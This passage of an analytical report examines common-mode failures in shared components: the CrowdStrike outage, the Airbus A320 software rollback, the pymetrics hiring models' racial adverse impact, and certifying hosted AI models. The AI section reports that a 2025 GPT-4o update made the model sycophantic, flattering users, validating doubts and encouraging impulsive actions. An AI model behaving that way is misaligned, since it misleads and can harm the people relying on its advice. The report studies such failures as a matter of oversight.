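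In 2021 NinjaLab found a similar leak in chips from another manufacturer, NXP, and spent between half a day and a day searching by hand for related certificates. Janovsky and colleagues repeated the search with the tool in 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library. Outsiders could do these searches only because the certificates were public.

Attackers can read the same documents and use a list of the most relied-on chips to see where finding one flaw would help them most. Secrecy would not have protected the 2017 keys, however, because anyone could recognise a weak key from the key itself.

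Tracing would work better if every certificate listed the product's libraries in machine-readable form. At present, people write the documents for human readers, and mistakes get through. For example, BSI's April 2026 report gives the correct expiry date in one place but still has the template's placeholder, "xx Month 20xx", in another.

Withdrawing a faulty component's certificate also does not remove the component from the products built on it. In 268 cases, a product's certificate was archived while other certified products still relied on that product, which then stayed in use under valid certificates for more than a year on average. Janovsky and colleagues describe one case in which the authorities archived four certificates together after someone found a vulnerability. A later certificate for electronic-passport software still cited the compromised components. The researchers could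 not tell whether the software used them or whether someone had forgotten to update the document.

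## Two faulty software versions in widely shared systems: CrowdStrike and the Airbus A320

Chips with Infineon's flaws stayed in use for years, partly because manufacturers usually couldn't update them once people had them. A maker that can update its product can repair a fault quickly, but it can also send a new fault to every user at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In November 2025 Airbus found that a recent version of its flight-control software might be unsafe, and airlines removed it from nearly 6,000 aircraft in three days.

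### The missing twenty-first input

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The part on the customer's machine, called the sensor, includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Windows can usually recover when an ordinary program crashes, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor's code and, between releases, by sending out small content files that specify which behaviour the sensor should detect. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that the company sent 10 to 12 content updates every day.

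CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. This version added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as every content file accepted any value for input 21, because the sensor then did not read that input.

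On 19 July a new file required the sensor to compare input 21 with a specific value. The code did not check that this input existed, so the sensor looked just past the end of the list, tried to read an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows.

### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the feature several times, but always in a way that avoided the fault. The 12 automated test cases and the stress test in March all accepted any value for input 21. Four sets of instructions that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April worked because they did the same. These tests and releases showed that the feature worked when input 21 was ignored, but not what would happen when that input was used.

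The last safeguard was a program called the Content Validator, which checked each file before release. It compared the July file with the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and not with the code, which supplied 20, so the file passed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on the validator, the March test and the earlier successes when it released the file. Running the file on a single Windows computer with the sensor installed would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

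### What Microsoft had certified

Microsoft tests and signs Windows drivers through its Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme, and CrowdStrike submits every new version of the sensor. During certification, the sensor uses the latest content files available. The July file did not exist when Microsoft certified the sensors it crashed. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data, not code, so it can send a new one without a new certificate.

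The certification therefore did not cover the faulty file. David Weston, who runs Windows security at Microsoft, said in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft’s Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident* that the file was "something Microsoft would never have seen" and that only CrowdStrike could interpret its format.

The certified driver was partly at fault, although SecurityWeek concludes that the cause was the content and not the driver as such. The check was missing from the sensor's code, and Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) locates the crash in CrowdStrike's driver. The tests for signed drivers include fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and can find this kind of weakness if it covers the content files. Certification missed a fault in the code it covered, and a later file outside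 its scope triggered that fault.

A version lock on the driver would not have helped, because nobody had changed the driver. Extending the lock to content files would have required ten or more new certificates a day.

### What the outage cost

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations.

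The most widely cited estimate of the outage's cost comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), published five days afterward. Parametrix put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. About a quarter of these companies were affected. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, followed by banks with $1.15 billion. Six airlines lost about $860 million on annual revenue of $187 billion, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million on revenue of $3.4 trillion.

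This is an early estimate from a company that sells insurance against such outages. It also leaves out smaller firms, public bodies, foreign companies and knock-on delays, so the full cost was probably higher.

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the loss. CyberCube, another analytics firm, estimated that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion, possibly their worst single cyber loss in 20 years, according to CIO Dive. Gorelick (2024) reports that CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. An insurer can cover many unrelated failures with the same reserves, but a common-mode failure causes all the claims at once.

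### Release to everyone at once

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to content files, which Meyers told the House went "to all customers in one session". A customer two versions behind still received the July file, and its computers crashed if their sensor version was 7.11 or later.

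The file was available for 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. If the company had sent it to 1% of the machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and at first people had to repair each one by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair method on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

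The main argument against staging is that customers still waiting for the latest content file are exposed to the newest attacks. At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike would send about 40,000 in a decade. If one in 40,000 causes a $5.4 billion loss, the average cost is $135,000 per update. By this rough calculation, staging is worthwhile if a two-hour delay costs those same companies less than $135,000 in extra successful attacks. That seems likely for a routine update, but less likely for one that blocks an attack already under way.

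CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages. Customers can choose to receive them early, at the general release or later, or to refuse them. Meyers said the company cannot override that choice, even for an urgent threat. He also said "we are now treating the content updates as code", according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

The remedy had been used before. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, added automatic rollback and moved code out of the kernel.

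Weston thinks staged release would prevent more outages than moving security software out of the kernel, because an ordinary program can also stop a computer from starting if it deletes the wrong file. Microsoft can refuse to sign the drivers of companies that ignore agreed release practices. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that members of Microsoft's programme for security vendors now commit to testing how they would respond to an incident and are improving how they release updates.

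### The A320's faulty version

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a page by the French investigation agency BEA, says the autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa.

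Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The affected aircraft had the ELAC B hardware model running software version L104. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), which required airlines to replace L104 with the earlier version L103+ before the next flight. EASA feared that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and put more stress on the aircraft than its structure could withstand.

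The newer version was less safe than the older one, although it was meant to improve safety. The update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, according to a FlightGlobal report that safety engineers cited in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. One participant found it astonishing that the makers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

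Nobody has yet proved that L104 caused the incident. The US National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation, which is still open. Its account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor. EASA acted on that possibility because the potential harm was severe and going back to the earlier version took little effort.

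Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that the software change took a few hours at most and mechanics could do it between flights, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA estimated three hours of labour, or $255, per aircraft.

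| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Airbus A320, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | Sensor 7.11 or later with the July content file | ELAC B with software L104 |
| Reach | About 8.5 million computers | About 6,000 aircraft potentially affected |
| Known failures | Nearly all within hours | One flight |
| Time from first failure to a response | 78 minutes at most | 29 days |
| Time to repair nearly all | 10 days | 3 days |

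### Why airlines could go back so quickly

Airlines could identify the affected aircraft because the aviation industry records which version of a component each aircraft carries. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive, lists the faulty computers and the L103+ replacements by part number. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft by model, but only about 550 of them had a configuration that might need the change. When authorities tried to trace the 2017 flaw in Infineon's library, they had no comparable list of the products that contained the library.

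The earlier version was also still available and acceptable to the regulator, so Airbus, unlike Infineon, did not have to write a patch and wait for its approval.

EASA then made the change compulsory by barring affected aircraft from flying until they had the replacement, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The FAA adopted EASA's directive the same day instead of writing its own technical requirements. Regulators can thus reuse findings that a component is unsafe, as well as findings that it is acceptable. CrowdStrike's customers had no comparable authority to coordinate them, though a legal order would not have helped them repair crashed computers by hand any faster.

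Central control also has a drawback. The emergency directive named L103+ as the only acceptable replacement, and EASA did not add later versions until July 2026. If L103+ had also turned out to have a serious fault, airlines would have needed EASA's permission to use anything else.

The potentially affected aircraft had also kept flying with L104 for a month before the three-day repair. Staged release would probably not have found the problem sooner, because the failure is so rare. If 6,000 aircraft had one such incident a year, a trial on 60 would take a hundred years on average to produce one. Staged release works well against a fault like CrowdStrike's, which appears within minutes on almost every machine. For rare faults, a company needs to investigate single incidents thoroughly, as Airbus did, and to be able to undo a release long after it is complete.

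### What the backup computers contributed

The A320 has two ELACs and three computers of a second type, two of which can also control the elevators. According to Brière and Traverse's 1993 description of the Airbus flight controls, the second type comes from a different manufacturer and uses a different processor. These computers are a dissimilar backup, like those the US nuclear regulator requires in reactors, and should keep the aircraft controllable if one software fault disables both ELACs.

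It is unclear whether these computers helped on the JetBlue flight. The BEA says that the aircraft probably pitched down while control was switching from one ELAC to the other, and that the autopilot corrected it. A second ELAC with the same software shares that software's faults. Even a different computer needs time to detect the problem and take over, and four or five seconds of wrong movement were enough to injure 22 people. The dissimilar computers made it reasonable to expect that a failed ELAC would not bring down the aircraft, but they did not justify leaving L104 in service.

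The A320 fault was also less likely to cause simultaneous failures because it was triggered by solar radiation, which has to corrupt particular data in a particular computer. Aircraft with the same weakness would usually fail at different times, whereas CrowdStrike sent the trigger to all its customers at once.

Some of CrowdStrike's customers had an unplanned fallback. Mac and Linux computers that ran Falcon did not crash, so a hospital with a few of them could have continued some of its work. At the House hearing, Representative Mark Green suggested that American Airlines had kept some systems running because they differed from the rest, but he gave no details.

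### Hosted AI models that change after approval

An aircraft's software changes when a mechanic installs a new version, and the airline knows about the change. A hosted AI model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change it for everyone without any action by the users, and the product may keep the same name. A certificate for one version therefore provides little evidence about the model after it changes.

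In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, which took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the new model could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

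If a regulator had certified GPT-4o on 20 April for answering patients' questions, a clinic relying on it through ChatGPT would have been using a different model by the following weekend. The certificate would still have been accurate about the version the regulator examined, but it would not have covered the model answering the clinic's patients, and the clinic might not have known.

OpenAI had tested the update, including on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The limited trial failed to stop the release because user approval is a poor measure of whether a model flatters people too much. Even a tiny trial would have revealed CrowdStrike's fault, since the computers stopped working, whereas an AI model that gives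 worse advice keeps running and may get higher ratings from its users.

OpenAI's first response was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This changed the model's behaviour without changing the model itself, much as CrowdStrike's content file changed how its sensor behaved without changing the sensor's code. To catch such changes, a version lock would need to cover the trained model, the system prompt, the safety filters, the tools and documents the model can use, and any rule for passing requests to another model. In a clearer example from 2026, the restored Fable 5 handed some coding tasks to Opus 4.8, so a certificate that named only Fable 5 would not have shown which model did the work.

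The EMA's version lock suits AIM-NASH because PathAI keeps the tool fixed. For a general-purpose hosted model, a certifier could require the provider to keep the approved configuration running separately from the public service, under its own version number. Relying parties would move to a new configuration only after the certifier approved it. This would cost the provider money and keep known faults in use for longer, so the determination would need an end date and a fast way to approve urgent repairs. The provider should also keep the previous approved configuration ready to restore. The A320 rollback was fast largely because the earlier version, L103+, already existed.

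If a provider changes its service too often for a certifier to examine each version, the certifier could approve the process for making changes instead. The approved process would specify the tests that each update must pass, the size and length of each release stage, and the results that trigger a rollback. Microsoft now wants something similar from security vendors. Approving the process gives weaker assurance, because the certifier has not examined the version in use and relies on tests chosen before anyone knew what the next fault would be.

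Relying parties can also check for changes by regularly running the same set of test cases. If an update raises a certified model's error rate from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors on 1,000 cases rises from 20 to 40. An alarm set to go off at more than 30 errors would detect the change about 94% of the time, with a false alarm in about 1% of checks. With only 100 cases, an alarm with a slightly higher false alarm rate would detect the change only about a fifth of the time. Forty relying parties could share the cost of a large test set, but they would then all miss any problem it didn't cover. For example, a thousand medical questions with known answers would not reveal sycophancy if none of them came from a patient who confidently stated a mistaken belief.

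## One hiring-algorithm vendor and 156 employers

Even a good test will miss a fault if nobody looks at the results in enough detail. Researchers at pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, found no worrying racial differences when they averaged its recommendations over many jobs. Outside researchers then looked at each job separately and found that, for Black applicants, about one job in ten showed a gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines on employment discrimination.

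Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. No regulator had certified the models of the vendor, pymetrics, but the employers were in much the same position as relying parties. They used another company's tool, and outside auditors had published a favourable report on how pymetrics built it.

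### One set of games, hundreds of models

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, then trains the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) reports that these employees are meant to be high performers. The model therefore measures how closely an applicant plays like those employees, which may not predict how well the applicant would do the job.

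The vendor, pymetrics, scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. It did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. The researchers did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

The 1,746 positions used 555 models, 42 of which served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score from both. The other models differed from each other but drew on the same 12 core games. pymetrics also stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried that result into every application they made through pymetrics during that period.

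### Adverse impact by race

Under US guidelines, a selection method has adverse impact on a group if the group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and chance is an unlikely explanation. If a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues applied this rule to each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. With hundreds of positions to test, some would fail by chance, so they used a stricter statistical threshold for the main results.

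| Group | Applications recommended | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applicants who applied to one | Share of the group's applications that went to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 30.7% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 1.1% | 0.8% |

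The last two columns are easy to confuse. The 26% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications, but Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports it as the share of Black applicants.

If the models at these positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Black women were especially exposed, because the positions with adverse impact on them made up 8.5% of those tested but received 43.8% of their applications.

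These figures probably understate the problem, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and many positions had too few who did. Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

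### How a pooled audit can pass

Suppose a vendor screens for three jobs, each with 500 White and 500 Black applicants.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 (60%) | 310 (62%) | 1.03 |
| Customer service | 290 (58%) | 285 (57%) | 0.98 |
| Finance | 300 (60%) | 210 (42%) | 0.70 |
| All three | 890 (59%) | 805 (54%) | 0.90 |

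The finance model fails clearly, but an auditor who sees only the last row would pass the vendor. The pooled pymetrics data give the same ratio, 0.90 (52.5% divided by 58.3%). Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

Pooling can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the model for one job recommends 60% of applicants of every race, and the model for another recommends 30%. If 80% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants choose the first job, the pooled rates are 54% for White applicants and 36% for Black applicants. The ratio is then 0.67, although neither model treats the groups differently.

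An auditor has a reason to combine results, because positions with few applicants provide little evidence. If the finance job had only 50 applicants from each group, with the same pass rates, the gap would not be statistically significant. A sensible compromise is to combine only positions that use the same model. New York City's guidance for its 2021 law on hiring algorithms appears to go further and merge data from different positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require results for each position.

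### What the 2020 audit had tested

In 2020 pymetrics paid a team from Northeastern University in advance to audit its software. The auditors were free to publish whatever they found. They read the code, confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as an input, and used doctored data to try to trick the system into approving a biased model, but failed. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the original report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limitations. pymetrics planned to give the report to its clients.

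Pymetrics' software tested each model separately, so the audit avoided the pooling mistake. But the software tested the models on a reference group, usually more than 10,000 earlier players with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who apply for a particular job may play differently from that group. A model also needed a ratio of only 0.8 to pass, so one that reached 0.81 on the reference group could easily fall below 0.8 with real applicants.

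Wilson and colleagues recognised that the reference group might not be representative. They took some reassurance from pymetrics' policy of rechecking models on real applicants and replacing any that failed, but the audit excluded those rechecks under their agreement with the company. Pymetrics' researchers later published results for real applicants, pooled across positions. Neither the audit nor the company's analysis therefore contains separate results for real applicants in each job.

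pymetrics (2023) says that it removes bias from every model before release and checks it again afterwards. The results of the 2026 study suggest that the later checks missed many failures or caught them late. The study covers four years of applications, so some of the 82 positions may have used models that pymetrics had already withdrawn. Its owner, Harver, did not answer a request for comment from Fortune, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

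### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means that a person fails at every position they apply to. Some people will be this unlucky even if employers decide independently, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen by chance. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance that $k$ independent positions all reject someone is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

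For three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants, multiplying the rates gives a 6% chance of rejection from all three. The calculation treats the three decisions as if they concerned three different, randomly chosen people. The researchers did this for the positions each person had applied to and compared the average with the actual share of people rejected from every position they applied to.

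Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them, whereas independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would give about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with an expected rate of roughly 1 in 6,000. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. Only 522 people made ten applications, so the 4% represents about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once through pymetrics, so they could not show this pattern.

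It is harder to tell how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor, because separate employers would also tend to agree when some applicants are better than others. Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 64% of the weak ones. The average rejection rate is 42%, about the same as in the pymetrics data. Even if the employers' errors are independent, about 8.5% of people who apply to four of them will be rejected by all four, compared with 10% in the study. For people who apply to ten, the same example gives only 0.6%, compared with 4% in the study, but that 4% is based on very few people.

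For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment without a shared vendor, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection was no more common there than the baseline, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be a distinctive feature of relying on one vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which left employers few real differences in quality to agree about. The experiment also generally did not send an identical résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés as one person's if they shared a name and certain other details. The experiment therefore cannot show how often separate employers would all reject the same real person. Sharing must account for some of the pymetrics excess, since some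 companies used the same model and nearly all the models reused old game results, but the study does not show how much.

### Results for jobs that people had not applied for

The people who failed everywhere may have applied for the wrong jobs. Researchers who study human recruiters can rarely check this, because they cannot ask a recruiter to judge someone who never applied. They can check it with software, since a fixed model always gives the same score for the same input. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored game results through 495 models. Because the company's systems had changed, only 939 people had usable results.

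Even the least successful of the 939 people got a recommendation from 52 models. The models were therefore far from identical, and someone turned away by one employer usually had a chance at another.

Since nobody applies for 495 different jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They took the models that had assessed each person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with them. If you applied to a bank, and someone else applied to that bank and an insurer, the insurer's model would join your list. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models from each list at random. To get the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, a person needed 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

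The exact figure is uncertain, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. Still, 25 is a lot of applications. Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants submitted 20 or more applications through pymetrics, although they may have applied elsewhere. And a recommendation only gets an applicant into the group that a recruiter considers.

### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing an algorithm could also hurt the employers, and a numerical example of the two-firm model by Kleinberg and Raghavan shows how much. The model works for any candidate values, so take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The firms do not know these values and rank the candidates with some error. In one standard model of such errors, the Mallows model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor $\phi$:

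$$\Pr(\text{ranking}) \propto \phi^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order. A higher $\phi$ means a more accurate ranking.

In this example, each firm's own judgement has $\phi = 2$, so the six possible rankings have probabilities 8/21, 4/21, 4/21, 2/21, 2/21 and 1/21, and each firm ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time. A vendor offers both firms an algorithm with $\phi = 2.15$, which ranks the best candidate first 59.5% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

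| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 1.272 instead of 1.241 if the rival uses its own judgement, and 1.233 instead of 1.230 if the rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 1.233 each, which is less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had kept their own judgement.

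The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. When the firms use their own judgement, the first hire is worth 1.429 on average and the second 1.054. With the shared algorithm, the first is worth 1.466 and the second 1.000. The second firm gets the runner-up on the shared list, who in this example is worth no more on average than a candidate picked at random.

The loss here is less than 1%, and it appears only if the algorithm is slightly better than the firms, which with these values means putting the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is less accurate, a firm whose rival has adopted it does better to keep its own judgement. If it is more accurate, both firms adopt it and hire better people than before. With the algorithm in the example, the overall result is best when only one firm adopts it, with an average hire of 1.251.

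### When the result holds

Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must on average be worth more than its second. A new ranking is then better than the next name on a ranking that another firm has already hired from. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival is more likely to leave a good candidate available.

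The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the firms and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own judgement. At some higher level of accuracy, it does equally well either way. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does only as well as a firm that uses its own judgement against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than if neither firm used it. A slightly better algorithm then gives both firms a reason to adopt it, even though both would still be better off if neither did.

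Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if each firm sees a candidate's true value plus Gaussian or Laplacian random error. With 15 candidates and Laplacian errors, the first condition can fail, and a firm may do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate ranking of its own. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, independence never helps, so every firm should use the most accurate ranking available.

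The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest, about 4% in one case and about 0.2% in another with three firms. They can be larger if a bad hire leaves a firm with a net loss. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work on firms that choose freely between shared and independent rankings, in which the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

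No one has shown that either condition holds for pymetrics' clients. Most of its models were each used by only one company, it passed or failed applicants instead of ranking them, and few people applied to more than one client. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell whether the employers hired better or worse people.

### Does sharing shut more people out?

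Hedden and Raghavan examine three objections to a shared algorithm: that it excludes people, gives applicants the wrong amount of control, and wastes information. They consider exclusion the best-known objection but find it unconvincing. They argue that the number of jobs is roughly fixed and that rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. If every firm uses the same ranking, the runner-up at one firm becomes the top remaining candidate at the next.

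A critic might answer that sharing an algorithm is still more dangerous for a racial group. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, one biased algorithm could put all the group's members in the bottom ten, whereas 90 separate algorithms are very unlikely to all do so. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a person can miss out without being near the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second will get no job if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

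Whether a single algorithm or a mixture is more likely to exclude a whole group from jobs depends on the algorithms available. If each one is extremely biased against some group, using a single algorithm guarantees that some group gets no jobs, while a mixture might avoid this. If none is that biased, a single algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no strong reason to think either case is more realistic.

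They also doubt that variety would spread unemployment more evenly over time. If one firm ranks three people A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, B gets no job, even if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

The pymetrics data cannot refute the argument about jobs, because they show whom pymetrics recommended, not who was hired. They are more relevant to the earlier stage of screening. Because pymetrics recommends everyone above its pass mark, the number of recommendations can vary even if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with a fixed pass mark, a person is more likely to succeed somewhere if the algorithms differ. A shared vendor can therefore reduce the number of people whom at least one recruiter considers, even if just as many people find work.

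Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this matters much by itself. They compare it to a sports team that had a chance when the season began but missed the playoffs. They concede that an interview can give a person practice and confidence, but passing the first screen is of little use to someone who never hears about it and doesn't get the job. That seems right for a single application, but it is less reassuring if the same people fail the first screen for months, since long unemployment can harm their health and make later employers less likely to interview them.

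The racial results show that a widely used vendor can have adverse impact at many employers, but not that 156 separate tools would have had less. Bommasani and colleagues note that Kline's team found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions in its experiment, where employers did not all share one vendor. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which system is worse. Pymetrics also did not shut any racial group out everywhere, since it recommended more than half of the applications from each of the four groups.

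The pymetrics case partly supports Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect. The vendor's records let researchers follow the same people across 156 employers, which would have been almost impossible with 156 separate systems. But pymetrics had those records all along, and outsiders could study them only because the company agreed. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access.

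### Control and lost information

The objection about control comes in two opposite forms. One is that applicants cannot improve their chances if every employer uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would consider things people can change, such as their education. They add that separate systems reward those who have the means to make many applications. This reply does not fit pymetrics well, because reusing game results for 330 days comes close to the strict system they treat as a caricature. Letting people replay the games sooner would help, and employers would not have to change vendors.

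The opposite worry is that a single test encourages people to learn tricks that raise their score without making them better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can also learn tricks for one firm's separate test. If a shared score averages several tests, a trick that works on only one of them raises the score less.

They take the objection about information more seriously. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each person's value. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate, but firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. So a shared algorithm can outperform separate ones, but only if it combines their information. Collecting every firm's judgement would be expensive and might defeat the purpose of buying a shared tool. The simulated firms also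 made independent errors, whereas real recruiters share prejudices and algorithms from different makers can share faults. The real-world advantage of separate systems is therefore probably smaller.

Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the worry that a shared algorithm will stop trying unfamiliar candidates. If a good type of candidate does badly in the first few trials, everyone who shares that information may give up on that type. Separate groups each have their own chance to discover that the type is good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model where people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has done better so far, separate groups identify the better option more often in the long run. The problem is smaller in hiring because firms cannot all hire the same favourite, but in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations separate algorithms still learned more than a single one of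 similar quality.

pymetrics' method seems open to this problem, because its models look for people who play like an employer's current staff. An applicant who would do the job well in an unfamiliar way may get a low score from many of them. Employers that follow the recommendations would then rarely hire such people, and so would have little evidence that the models were wrong.

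## Independently built programs and language models that fail together

A certifier that doesn't want everyone to depend on one component could approve several, so that relying parties can choose between them or run two and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on how correlated the components' errors are. A second tool, even one built by a different company, is a weak check if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first.

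Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish railways used two for signalling, with the lights turning red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates expected voting to make up for less testing of each version. The approach assumed that separately written programs fail independently, but nobody tested that assumption rigorously until the mid-1980s.

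### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

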